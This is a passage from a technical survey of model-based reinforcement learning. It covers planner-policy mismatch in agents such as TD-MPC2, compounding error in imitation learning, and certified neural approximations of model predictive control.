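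Training with a search only two steps deep produced a reasonably good policy, even in Sokoban and Go. More search after training didn't reliably help. On the seven tasks other than Go, using 625 simulations per move instead of the usual 10 to 50 (depending on the task) lowered the median score by 4.7 percentage points. The agent in *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) matched MuZero's Atari results without deep search. It learned a model to support its training but chose its actions directly with its policy network. Deep search is therefore unnecessary for strong play on Atari, but it may still be needed for Go.

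### Planning away from the policy

MuZero learns its model from games it plays using its own search and policy, so it has little data on actions it would avoid. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues measured the effect of this in two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and in the Atari game Breakout. From many states, they listed every sequence of four or eight actions and compared the model's predicted rewards with the true ones. The prediction error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

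One round of planning can improve the policy only so far, because the model can be inaccurate for policies much better than those it was trained on. On two control tasks, He and colleagues used models from early in training to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later, and the models made large errors. A search with an early model could therefore miss a much better strategy because the model would underestimate its value. The agent has to improve its policy a little, act on it, retrain the model on the new experience and search again.

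To test planning on its own, He and colleagues replaced the learned prior with equal probabilities for all actions, and the value network with simulated play inside the model. The search then failed completely on Lunar Lander and Breakout, and on Cart Pole it did much worse than the same search with a perfect model. With the learned prior restored, planning beat the policy alone on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not on Breakout. The prior therefore saves time and also keeps the search among actions for which the model has relevant data. These were three small, deterministic tasks, and He and colleagues caution that models trained to reconstruct observations might generalise better.

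A perfect model wouldn't remove the problem, because the value network has the same weakness. When Hamrick and colleagues gave trained agents the true simulator and a breadth-first search, which tries every action without consulting the prior, performance collapsed. In Sokoban, for example, five simulations are enough to try every available action once and choose the one with the highest estimated value, but this method did far worse than following the policy. The likely reason is that the value network had rarely encountered the results of actions the policy avoids, and a single overestimate among them is enough to make the search choose a bad action.

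## When the planner and its policy drift apart

In expert iteration, the policy learns to imitate the search, so the two stay fairly close. TD-MPC2 plans three steps ahead with MPPI but doesn't train its policy to imitate the planner, so the two can drift far apart. The planner chooses the actions and collects the data, but the value function that scores the end of each plan estimates the return of the separate, weaker policy.

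### How TD-MPC2 learns

The agent alternates between acting and training:

1. The planner chooses an action a in state s. The agent carries it out, receives a reward r, reaches a new state s′, and stores all four in a memory of up to a million steps.
2. The world model learns from these records to predict rewards and next states.
3. The value function Q learns to output r + γQ(s′, A(s′)) for the recorded state and action.
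4. The policy A learns to output actions for which Q is high, with a small bonus for variety.

In step 3, the reward comes from the planner's action, but A(s′) is the action the policy would take next. After many updates, Q(s, a) therefore estimates the return (the total discounted reward) from taking action a and then following the policy. Using the planner's next action instead would require a search for every training example. To save computation, Sikchi, Zhou and Held had earlier made the same choice in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020), and they called the resulting mismatch between planner and policy "actor divergence".

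The policy can be much worse than the planner. Spieler and Behnke ran trained TD-MPC2 agents with and without planning on tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated bodies, where the maximum score is 1,000. On Acrobot, which has one motor, the planner scored 595 and the policy alone 551. The scores were 933 and 298 for a walking dog, and 899 and 142 for a walking humanoid.

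Ye and Elsheikh (2026), in *DPMPC*, split the value function's error into two parts:

estimate − planner's return = (estimate − policy's return) + (policy's return − planner's return)

The first part is an ordinary estimation error. The second is the mismatch between the planner and the policy, which remains even if the value function predicts the policy's return exactly. Suppose that from some state the planner would collect a return of 90 and the policy would collect 30. An estimate of 50 is then 20 too high for the policy but 40 too low for the planner.

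### Why the errors persist

In ordinary reinforcement learning, overestimates are often corrected because the agent tries the overestimated action, gets less reward than expected, and lowers its estimate. In TD-MPC2, the policy learns to prefer overestimated actions, but the planner decides what the agent does. If the planner predicts poor rewards within its three steps, it chooses other actions. The memory then contains few of the states the policy would visit, while step 3 keeps using value estimates for the policy's actions.

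*A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) gives another reason for the drift. The policy moves towards a nearby peak of Q, which is unlikely to be the peak the planner found when there are many action dimensions.

*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the delay in correcting values with a six-state world that has two terminal states. The planner has access to all the rewards and looks one step ahead, but its value for one terminal state is wrong. When it starts on the left, it takes the best route, collects 10 in reward and never visits the other terminal state, but when it starts on the right, the wrong value leads it to the worse ending.

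Suppose the terminal states are A and B. Both are truly worth 0, but the value function assigns B a value of 5. The rewards below, apart from the 10, are also made up for illustration.

| Start | Ending | Known reward | Estimated value | Planner's score | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Left | B | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Right | A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Right | B | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

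An agent that always starts on the left can run for a thousand episodes without learning that B is worth nothing, because its planner makes good decisions there and avoids B. When it first starts on the right, the uncorrected error leads it to choose B, and it gets 1 instead of 3. An agent that chose its ending by estimated value alone would have gone to B from the left in its first episode and corrected the error.

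In this small world, one visit to B corrects the value. Lin and colleagues argue that errors are much harder to correct in TD-MPC2, because they spread from state to state through the training targets and change the policy, which can widen the mismatch.

### How large the errors are

Lin and colleagues compared TD-MPC2's value estimates at the start of an episode with the average return of 100 episodes in which the policy acted without the planner. The estimates were too high by 15% on Hopper-Stand, a task with four action dimensions, and by 231% on Dog-Trot. For a humanoid with 61 action dimensions, they were too high by 2,159% on a running task and 746% on a task that involved walking over slopes.

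An error of 2,159% means that the estimate was almost 23 times the true return. The percentages are so large partly because the policy's true return is so small that even a modest absolute error is a large multiple of it. In Spieler and Behnke's tests, TD-MPC2's policy alone scored 8 on the running task and 14 on the slopes, where a successful agent scores about 700.

When Spieler and Behnke repeated the measurement on Dog Run, they found a smaller gap. TD-MPC2 overestimated values early in training but underestimated them at the end. They suspect the mechanism is more complicated than systematic overestimation.

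### A bound on the planner's shortfall

Sikchi and colleagues proved a limit on how far a planner's return can fall short of the best possible return:

shortfall ≤ 2/(1 − γᴴ) · [C + ε_p/2 + γᴴε_v]

H is the planning horizon, and the bracket contains one term for each source of error:

- C is the effect of model error. It equals ε_m · [R(γ + 2γ² + … + (H−1)γᴴ⁻¹) + γᴴHV], where R is the largest possible reward and V the largest possible value. The model error ε_m runs from 0, when the predicted distribution over next states is always right, to 1, when in some state it doesn't overlap with the true one at all.
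- ε_p is the search error, or how far the chosen plan falls short of the best plan the search could have found.
- ε_v is the value function's largest error in any state, compared with the value of acting optimally. The factor γᴴ discounts it because the value function only enters at the end of the plan.

A longer horizon reduces the influence of value errors but gives model errors more time to build up. With γ = 0.99, a planner with a three-step horizon can lose about 65 units of return for each unit of value error, compared with 198 for an agent that looks only one step ahead. By this measure, TD-MPC2, which plans three steps ahead, can tolerate about three times as much value error as the one-step agent.

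The bound is too loose to predict performance. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so the bound excludes nothing once the value error reaches about 1.5 or the model error reaches 0.005. A deterministic model has a model error of 1 if it predicts even a slightly wrong state.

Lin and colleagues adapted the bound to TD-MPC2 by comparing the value function with the policy's measurable return instead of the optimal value. This multiplies the value term by (1 + γ²)/(1 − γ)², or about 19,800, so a value error of 0.0001 is enough to make the bound useless.

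Lin and colleagues also derived an upper limit, which they call "quite loose", on the performance gap between planner and policy. With a three-step horizon, this limit can grow about 66-fold with every round of training. They conclude that the gap tends to accumulate, but a growing upper limit can't show that the gap itself grows.

*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured how much higher TD-MPC2 scored its final plans than its policy's proposals. This gap kept growing during training for a running dog and a running humanoid. On a simpler walking robot, the policy performed almost as well as the planner.

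### Restraining the planner

One way to reduce the mismatch is to keep the planner close to the policy, as Sikchi and colleagues did in their agent, LOOP. Its planner draws its first candidates from a mixture of the policy's actions and the previous plan, shifted forward by one step. It then reweights the candidates by predicted return, as MPPI does, for a limited number of rounds, so the final plan can't move arbitrarily far from the first candidates. LOOP improved performance on simulated locomotion, manipulation and driving tasks, both when the agent collected its own data and when it learned from a fixed dataset.

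Lin and colleagues object that restraining the search reduces exploration, and therefore how much the agent learns from each step. They point out that LOOP performed worse than the original TD-MPC, which has no such restraint. The two agents differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the restraint.

Spieler and Behnke's gradient planner provides some independent support. It also stays close to the policy, because it makes only small changes to the policy's proposals. When they used it throughout training, it matched or beat MPPI on simpler problems but did somewhat worse on high-dimensional ones such as Dog Run. They attribute the worse results to less exploration, which let the agent settle too early on mediocre behaviour. Reduced exploration matters less with a fixed dataset, because the agent can't explore anyway. In that setting, Sikchi and colleagues drew all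 the initial candidates from the policy.

### Moving the policy towards the planner

TD-M(PC)² leaves the planner free and changes the policy's training. The policy learns to maximise the average, over its own actions a, of

Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s) + β log μ(a|s)

Here π is the policy's distribution over actions and μ is the distribution that the planner produced when it visited the state. The first two terms are the same as in TD-MPC2. The third lowers the score of actions that the planner was unlikely to take, for which the value function has little data. Lin and colleagues made this change with fewer than ten new lines of code and no additional searches.

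This more than doubled TD-MPC2's average score after two million steps on HumanoidBench, a collection of tasks for the humanoid with 61 action dimensions. It also greatly reduced the overestimation on all four tasks where it had been measured. On the DeepMind Control Suite, scores rose on three dog tasks but stayed about the same on the humanoid tasks.

In a further test on two tasks, Lin and colleagues removed Q from the policy's objective. The policy then learned only to favour the planner's actions, but it did nearly as well. On these tasks, avoiding unfamiliar actions therefore seems to matter more than finding the action with the highest Q.

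The planner's past behaviour includes its early failures, and the agent never replaces the stored distributions with better ones. Keeping the policy close to them too early in training can trap it in poor behaviour. To avoid this, Lin and colleagues switch on the third term only after the value estimates pass a threshold, which took about 100,000 steps on one humanoid running task.

BMPC, the agent that Wang and colleagues built on TD-MPC2, trains its policy only to imitate the planner's distribution over actions, and it updates the examples that the policy imitates. The value function learns from the current policy's actions inside the world model, so its targets don't depend on what an older planner did.

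Fresh examples require new searches. Earlier agents that used reanalysis searched again for at least 99% of their training samples and discarded the results after one use. BMPC's *lazy reanalysis* searches again for only 20 samples in every tenth batch of 256, or about 0.8% of all samples, and puts the results back into memory for later batches. This adds 10–20% to training time. Searching less often slowed learning considerably, while searching more often brought little benefit.

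On the seven hardest tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, BMPC needed an average of 90,000 steps to reach 90% of its final score, while TD-MPC2 needed 360,000 to reach the same level. BMPC's policy alone was almost as good as its planner on these tasks. In Spieler and Behnke's tests, the policy scored 930 on Dog Walk and the planner 937. A gap remained on HumanoidBench, where the policy scored 208 at climbing stairs and 121 at navigating a maze, while the planner scored 403 and 349.

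Wang and colleagues also tested why imitation helps. They gave TD-MPC2 a second policy that imitated the planner and used it to propose plans, but kept learning values from the original policy. Performance improved only when the values also came from the imitating policy. Byravan and colleagues had suspected a similar mismatch when they added imitation to their own agent, but this experiment shows more specifically that the benefit comes from better values, not better proposals.

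### Stale and oversimplified targets

Most of BMPC's imitation targets come from searches that used an older policy and value function. Wang and colleagues consider these targets fresh enough, and their results suggest that they are for learning good behaviour. But Ye and Elsheikh, whose agent DPMPC refreshes its stored searches at the same rate, attribute part of its remaining value error to outdated searches.

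They also object that BMPC's policy, like TD-MPC2's, outputs a normal distribution, which can't represent two separate good actions, such as the two detours around the obstacle. In one state of a pendulum task, their planner pushed as hard as possible in one direction in 52% of searches and in the opposite direction in the other 48%. In such states, some mismatch between the planner and the policy remains however long the policy trains.

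DPMPC replaces the normal distribution with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an action over several steps and can represent separate peaks. It keeps the results of up to two searches for each stored state and gives more weight to actions with higher estimated value. Ye and Elsheikh compared the estimates with the planner's return, so their figures include both the mismatch and the estimation error and aren't comparable with those of Lin and colleagues. On the humanoid running task, BMPC's error was 55% after 1.2 million steps and 76% after 2 million, while DPMPC's was about 7% at both points.

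When Ye and Elsheikh switched DPMPC's policy back to a normal distribution, the agent learned the running task slowly and erratically, so the shape of the policy distribution clearly affected learning. They did not report value errors for this version, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in accuracy came from the diffusion model.

### Comparing the remedies

*Beyond Policy Alignment* compares several of these agents on 13 HumanoidBench tasks. Its own method, PL-MPC, builds on TD-M(PC)². When training the policy, it weights imitation by each episode's total reward. It also uses value targets that include up to three rewards before relying on an estimate, and its planner penalises disagreement among the value functions. The last row averages the paper's scores over all 13 tasks.

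| Task | TD-MPC2 | BMPC | TD-M(PC)² | PL-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 891 | 651 | 922 | 911 |
| Running | 196 | 358 | 852 | 658 |
| Slopes | 210 | 498 | 902 | 910 |
| Stairs | 66 | 445 | 387 | 461 |
| Hurdles | 86 | 165 | 199 | 466 |
| Balancing on a moving board | 102 | 104 | 98 | 387 |
| Average of 13 tasks | 362 | 527 | 674 | 702 |

The TD-MPC2 scores come from published runs of two million steps, while the other agents trained for three million, so the table somewhat exaggerates their lead over TD-MPC2.

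TD-M(PC)² did better than BMPC on average even though it never refreshes its stored searches, possibly because the two methods measure closeness in opposite directions. BMPC minimises KL(p‖π), where p is the planner's distribution and π is the policy's. The extra term in TD-M(PC)² works more like KL(π‖p), which lets a policy settle on one of several good actions. Lin and colleagues also tried an imitation method based on KL(p‖π), which reduced overestimation but could make training unstable.

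Bringing the policy closer to the planner did not improve balancing on a moving board. If the planner rarely balances successfully, a policy that stays close to it has few successes to learn from. PL-MPC's average score was 387, but its runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 255. Its longer value targets helped with balancing, but the average score on hurdles was higher without them (530 versus 466).

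PL-MPC also did better in a test on a real robot arm, which had to place a wrench over a nut. On the nut size used in training, PL-MPC succeeded in 23 of 31 trials and TD-M(PC)² in 19, but a gap of four trials is too small to establish a difference between the methods.

### How closely values and policy must match

Spieler and Behnke's experiments with their planner, Dream-MPC, show how much the mismatch reduces performance after training. They changed only how trained TD-MPC2 and BMPC agents chose actions. The scores are averages over eight DeepMind Control tasks.

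| Trained agent | Policy alone | Dream-MPC | MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 367 | 433 | 657 |
| BMPC | 706 | 725 | 711 |

TD-MPC2's policy was weak, and small improvements to a few proposals closed less than a quarter of the gap between the policy and MPPI. The agent needed MPPI's hundreds of random candidates to find good actions far from those the policy produced. BMPC's policy already performed nearly as well as planning on these tasks.

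Even when a policy is good, a value function learned from different behaviour can misjudge its returns. Spieler and Behnke ran BMPC's policy on Dog Run and compared its returns with the estimates of three value functions. BMPC's own value function slightly overestimated the returns overall but was quite accurate for the best episodes. The value function of a TD-MPC2 agent trained without a planner greatly underestimated the returns and gave almost the same value to every episode, good or bad. Its training data probably contained no actions that led to high returns. The value function of a TD-MPC2 agent trained with MPPI also underestimated the returns, but by much less, and it was fairly accurate for episodes with low returns.

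MPPI's exploration therefore improves the value function even though it creates the mismatch. The value function doesn't have to come from exactly the same policy, but its training data must cover the states and actions it will score. This experiment used only one task, so it can't establish how much coverage is enough.

The same study roughly measures how much planning protects an agent from value errors. With BMPC on Dog Run, episodes with larger value errors tended to have lower returns. The rank correlation, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation and 0 is none, was −0.74 for the policy alone, −0.66 with MPPI and −0.59 with Dream-MPC. This is consistent with a short search reducing, but not removing, an agent's dependence on accurate values. However, an unusual event such as a fall could both lower the return and make it harder to predict, so the correlation doesn't prove that value errors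 caused the low returns.

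## Small imitation errors that grow in closed loop

The amortisation gap measures a policy's mistake in a single state. But an agent acts *in closed loop*, so each action determines the state in which the policy chooses the next. A slightly wrong action can lead to a state slightly unlike those in the training data, where the policy makes a larger mistake and moves further from that data. Because of this *compounding error*, a policy that copied its planner almost perfectly in training can still fail in use.

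### Two policies with the same training error

Suppose the state changes according to s' = 1.5s + a. If the action a is always 0, any deviation of the state from 0 grows by half at every step. The planner chooses a = −s in every state s. Every demonstration starts at 0, so the state stays there, and the training data contains only the state 0 and the action 0.

One policy trained on this data always outputs 0.01. Another outputs −s + 0.01. Both are wrong by exactly 0.01 on the training data.

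| Step | State if the action is always 0.01 | State if the action is −s + 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.019 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 66 | 0.02 |

The policies differ only in how they respond to states that the planner never visited, so more demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. Greater accuracy also helps little. If the constant output were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the state would still reach 66, and it would take fewer than six extra steps to get there.

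### The classical bounds

Suppose a task lasts T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the policy disagrees with the expert's action with probability ε in the states the expert visits. In 2010, Ross and Bagnell proved that the policy's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The policy can make its first mistake at any of the T steps, with probability at most ε at each, and that mistake can add up to 1 to the cost of as many as T steps. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound on the extra cost is 10, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step.

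Quadratic growth can occur, at least in the worst case. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. A program with an error rate of 0.001 when given the correct previous item can make an average of 4.7 mistakes in 100 items when it has to use its own predictions instead.

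The bound is better for a policy whose error rate is ε in the states it reaches itself. Its extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately after it. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small. With u = 2 and the same T and ε as before, the bound is 0.2. If one mistake is fatal, as when a robot walks off a ledge, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

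### DAgger

Training on demonstrations keeps the error low only in the expert's states. Ross and colleagues' remedy, *DAgger* (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects training examples in the policy's states too:

1. Let the expert act, record the states and its actions, and train a policy on them.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states.
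4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the policy that performs best in validation.

In the example above, the policy that always outputs 0.01 drifts through the states 0.01, 0.025 and 0.0475. The planner outputs −0.01, −0.025 and −0.0475 in those states, so the next policy can learn to output −s after a single round.

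Early policies may reach states that a better policy would never visit. The expert can therefore choose some of the actions in step 2, with its share shrinking each round. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest version, in which the expert acts only in the first round, often worked best.

They also proved that, with enough data per round and a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of no more than uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the lowest average error that any single policy could achieve on the states from all the rounds. DAgger therefore can't compensate for a network that is too small to represent the expert's behaviour.

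### A planner as the expert

DAgger needs an expert who can give the right action in states reached by the learned policy. This is awkward for people. For example, a driver watching a recording has to name a steering angle without feeling how the car responds. A planner can start from any state, so it can supply actions for the policy's states as easily as for its own. Ross and colleagues used a human expert for a racing game and a near-optimal planner for *Super Mario Bros.*, and DAgger outperformed earlier methods in both.

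Expert iteration has the same structure, with the search as the expert. Byravan and colleagues' agents also visited some of the states the policy reaches, but their imitation term trained the policy to copy whichever action the agent had taken, while DAgger would always have trained it to copy the planner's action.

Each answer requires a search. At V-JEPA 2-AC's 16 seconds per action, 10,000 answers would take about 44 hours. The answers are also only as good as the world model, and a drifting policy leads the agent to states where the model has the least data. The agent can reduce this problem by retraining the world model on the same recordings.

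### Why continuous actions are harder

The T²ε bound treats every action as either right or wrong. This suits chess moves, but a learned steering angle is almost never exactly right, so ε is close to 1 and the bound is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example with smooth functions of one variable, where a learner with n examples can get within about 1/n of the correct output and still have an expected 0–1 error rate of 100%.

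Small errors might still be harmless if the system itself is forgiving. Simchowitz and colleagues tested this idea under assumptions that seem to favour the learner:

- The system and the expert are smooth and contain no randomness.
- The system is stable, so the effect of any disturbance shrinks exponentially. This holds both when the expert is in control and when nobody is.
- The learner has only recordings of the expert. It doesn't know the system's equations, and it can't experiment or ask questions.
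- The learned policy is "simple". Its average action depends smoothly on the current state alone, and any random noise it adds has the same distribution in every state.

They proved that some tasks of this kind allow a small training error but produce an error in use that is larger by a factor proportional to 1.05ᵀ, where T is the number of steps. For 20 steps, 1.05ᵀ is only 2.7, but for 200 steps it exceeds 17,000. The growth stops at a ceiling, which is lower for policies that can respond more sharply to changes in the state. The result doesn't depend on the learning method, so it also applies to offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded rewards as well as actions.

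If the system is unstable without control, the factor rises to 2ᵀ, and in the worst case no policy, however complicated, can avoid this. The number of state dimensions this second result requires grows with the logarithm of T. Both results show that such tasks exist, but not that typical robot tasks are like this.

### Two systems that look the same

The proof uses two systems that produce identical demonstrations but need opposite corrections. With one choice of the paper's free parameter, and with a state (x, y) and an action (u, v), they are:

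System 1: x' = 1.4x + 0.6y + u, y' = −0.6x + 0.2y + v
System 2: x' = −0.9x + 0.6y + u, y' = 0.2y + v

Without any action, both systems settle at 0. In system 1, x would grow by itself, but y holds it back.

The demonstrations start with x = 0. In both systems, the expert responds to y with u = −0.6y and v = 0, which keeps x at exactly 0. The demonstrations therefore contain no information about how to respond to x.

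A learner that copies the expert will use u = kx − 0.6y, where k is a guess. The two y terms in the equation for x cancel, leaving:

System 1: x' = (1.4 + k)x
System 2: x' = (k − 0.9)x

A deviation in x shrinks in system 1 only if k is between −2.4 and −0.4, and in system 2 only if k is between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value of k works for both. The best compromise, k = −0.25, makes the deviation grow by 15% per step in either system. By copying the expert's response to y, the learner has cancelled the influence that kept system 1 stable. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it wouldn't imitate the expert.

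The full construction also needs a source of small deviations in x. Half of the demonstrations start in a separate region, where the expert's action follows a curve too complicated to determine exactly from a finite number of examples. The learner's error there pushes x slightly away from 0, and this deviation then grows.

Simchowitz and colleagues ran several learning methods on a system of this type. As they trained a network with squared error, its error on held-out demonstrations fell, but it performed worse when controlling the system. Random actions caused larger errors at first but eventually did better than all the learned policies, because the system's own stability kept those errors from accumulating.

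### How a policy can escape

The lower bound for stable systems applies only to simple policies, and its construction can fail under a looser definition of "simple". For example, suppose x' = ±1.5x + a, where the sign is fixed but unknown. No smooth policy that always responds to x in the same way can be safe for both signs. But a policy that alternates between a = −1.5x and a = +1.5x brings x to 0 within two steps, because one of the two actions cancels the system's own movement. If the other action comes first, x triples in size before reaching 0. A policy with memory can also infer the sign from the result of its first action.

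Randomness can help if it depends on the state. A policy that picks −1.5x or +1.5x by coin toss has a 50% chance of reaching 0 at each step. Diffusion policies can represent this kind of choice, and in Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations they did better than ordinary networks. So a diffusion policy may be useful even when the expert has only one way of doing the task.

*Action chunking* helped further. The policy outputs several actions at once and executes them without observing the state in between. If the system is stable on its own, errors fade during each chunk because the policy cannot amplify them.

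Another remedy is to collect better data. If the expert's recordings also cover states around its usual path, for instance because someone added noise to its actions, they show how to correct deviations. The imitator's error when deployed then grows at most in proportion to task length. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies in response to the lower bounds.

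Another idea is to divide the range of actions into bins, so the policy can match the expert's choice exactly. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) examines this approach while controlling the rounding error. The error has to be controlled because Simchowitz and colleagues' results imply that it too can grow exponentially.

In robotics, action chunking has benefits besides limiting compounding error. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. A person's action was easiest to predict from the observation ten steps earlier. Policies that chose one action at a time from an old observation did at least as well as policies that executed chunks, so part of chunking's advantage comes from matching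 the delays in human behaviour. A policy that imitates a planner wouldn't gain from this, because a planner responds to the current state.

### Which escapes a world model opens

The lower bound for stable systems also assumes that the learner doesn't know the dynamics. A learner that knew them could reject every policy that makes the system unstable. A world model trained on the same demonstrations as the policy doesn't provide this knowledge. The demonstrations fit systems 1 and 2 equally well, because x never leaves 0 in either.

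The agent has to get data from elsewhere, but it may not need much. If it starts with x = 1 and y = 0 and does nothing, x moves to 1.4 in system 1 and to −0.9 in system 2, so one trial is enough to tell which system it is in. Agents that act, retrain their world model and plan again collect such data as they go, while agents that learn only from recordings depend on how varied those recordings are.

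A world model that is accurate around the usual path makes several remedies easy to apply. The planner can start from slightly disturbed states and provide the spread-out examples that the demonstrations lack. The agent can also train its policy on long imagined runs, as Dreamer does. In the opening example, 20 imagined steps would show that always outputting 0.01 performs extremely badly, which can't be seen from squared error on the demonstrations.

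Planners already produce action chunks, but executing them without feedback is risky in an unstable system. If s' = 1.5s + a, any initial deviation grows by a factor of about 26 over a chunk of eight fixed actions before the agent observes the state again. Replanning at every step avoids this. An agent could also react most of the time and plan only when a state seems unfamiliar.

### Designing the planner to tolerate the network's errors

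Control engineers have trained networks to imitate MPC since the 1990s. They usually know the system's equations, so they can try to prove that the network will keep the system within limits such as a maximum temperature or a minimum distance from a wall.

Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, treat the network's error as a disturbance that the planner must be able to withstand:

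1. Choose the largest error ε that the network may make in its action.
2. Calculate how far an error of this size could push the state at each step of a plan.
3. Make the planner keep at least this distance from every limit.
4. Run the planner in a dense grid of states, and train the network on its answers.
5. Check that the network's error can't exceed ε between the grid points.

For step 5, the engineers need to know how quickly the planner's action and the network's action can change with the state. If these rates are at most L₁ and L₂, the error on the grid points is at most e, and every state lies within a distance δ of a suitable grid point, the error is at most

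e + (L₁ + L₂)δ

The bound then applies to every state the agent can reach, not only those in the demonstrations, so the network's errors can't lead the agent to a state the guarantee doesn't cover.

Alsmeier and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables. They allowed an error of 0.05, which required a δ of 0.006 and 6.4 million training examples. The network took 0.59 milliseconds per action, compared with 20.73 for the planner. In 16,000 decisions it never broke a limit, and its largest error was 0.0009.

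The number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. By the paper's formula, a system with ten variables and the same range and spacing would need on the order of 10¹⁸ examples. The safety margins can also become large. In a simulation of a drone that moves only up and down, the effect of an error could grow by 5% per step. With a 30-step plan, the margins at the last constrained step removed 31% of the permitted range of heights and 37% of the range of speeds.

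The certificate also has conditions that are hard to check. Alsmeier and colleagues estimated the planner's rate of change numerically. The planner's action can also change abruptly between neighbouring regions of the state space, so the bound holds only if each state has a nearby training example in the same region, which a dense grid doesn't guarantee.

### Certifying stability from the cost of the plan

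*Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Margellos and Cannon, 2026) uses a network that outputs a whole plan, which a short series of simple optimisation problems then adjusts until it respects the limits. The network doesn't have to match the planner's actions. The paper instead examines how much worse the adjusted plan is than the best one, as measured by the planner's objective.

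If this extra cost is small enough in every state, the lowest achievable cost V changes from one step to the next according to

V(next state) ≤ ρ · V(current state) + β

Here ρ is below 1, and β is the part of the extra cost that remains even close to the target. The system therefore approaches the target until V is at most about β/(1 − ρ). For example, with ρ = 0.9 and β = 0.1, V would settle at or below 1.

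The test system was two connected water tanks, with the water levels as its state. Only 38.56% of the network's plans stayed within all the limits, but 99.92% did after up to ten adjustments. The network and the adjustments together took 1.33 milliseconds, compared with 140.26 milliseconds for the planner.

This doesn't yet prove that the controller is stable. The calculation of β relies on random samples. These give 99% confidence that the bound holds for at least 95% of the states in each region, but the proof requires it to hold for every state. Wang and colleagues state this limitation.

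### Checking each plan before using it

Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, avoid the need for an accurate network. Their controller always keeps a safe plan in reserve and uses the network's plan only if it passes a check:

1. The network outputs a complete plan for the current state.
2. The controller simulates this plan once. The plan passes if it respects every limit and ends in a region around the target where a simple, known controller can keep the system safe.
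3. If the new plan passes and costs no more than the stored plan, the controller adopts it. Otherwise it keeps the stored plan.
4. The controller executes the first action of the chosen plan.
5. It removes that action, adds one from the simple controller at the end, and stores the result as the new safe plan.

If the controller starts with a safe plan, it always has one. After the first action, the rest of a safe plan is still safe, and the simple controller can safely extend it. The cost of the plan also falls at every step, so the system converges to the target even if the network is poor.

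In the opening example, a plan of ten actions of 0.01 each moves the state from 0 to 1.13. If the final region includes only states within 0.1 of the target, the agent can detect this drift with a single simulation before it moves. The stored plan, which does nothing, keeps the state at 0.

Hose and colleagues simulated a chemical reactor with two state variables and a quadcopter with ten. Without the check, the network stayed within the limits in 99.9% of the reactor runs but in only 84.8% of the quadcopter runs. With the check, every run was safe. In one flight, the network's plans passed the check for the first 0.6 seconds, and then the quadcopter hit a wall under the unchecked network. The checked controller avoided the wall by using its stored plan for three steps.

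The quadcopter used its stored plan 8% of the time, mostly because the network's plan would have broken a limit. The reactor used its stored plan 49% of the time, almost always because that plan scored better on the control objective than the network's. Preparing the quadcopter's network required solving 9.6 million planning problems and used about 4,100 processor-core hours.

| System | State variables | Source of the guarantee | Planner | Network, with any checks | Speedup |
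|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone height | 2 | Safety margins | 41.79 ms | 0.52 ms | 80× |
| Reactor (Alsmeier and colleagues) | 4 | Safety margins | 20.73 ms | 0.59 ms | 35× |
| Water tanks | 2 | Adjusted plans, stability not fully proved | 140.26 ms | 1.33 ms | 105× |
| Reactor (Hose and colleagues) | 2 | Check and stored plan | 430 ms | 0.083 ms | 5,200× |
| Quadcopter | 10 | Check and stored plan | 1,592 ms | 0.211 ms | 7,500× |

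The speedups aren't directly comparable, because the planners used different software. The two largest also favor the network, because Hose and colleagues' planner started every search from scratch. Even so, their method was about ten times as fast as a single iteration of that planner.

A stored plan can safeguard a search as well as a policy. In Schwenkel, Gharbi and colleagues (2018), *Online learning with stability guarantees*, the controller stores its earlier solutions and starts a new search from one of them only if that solution's objective value is no higher than that of the previous plan shifted forward by one step. The stability guarantee therefore holds for any method of learning from the stored solutions.

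All these guarantees rely on a known model. Hose and colleagues' stored plan is safe only if the system goes where the simulation predicts, and they leave model errors to future work. If each action moved the agent twice as far as predicted, the check could approve a plan that hits a wall. Alsmeier and colleagues' safety margins can also absorb model errors, but only up to a limit the designer knows in advance. Engineers may be able to derive such a limit from a reactor's equations, but a world model trained on recordings comes with no such limit for states the recordings don't cover.

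## Deciding when to plan

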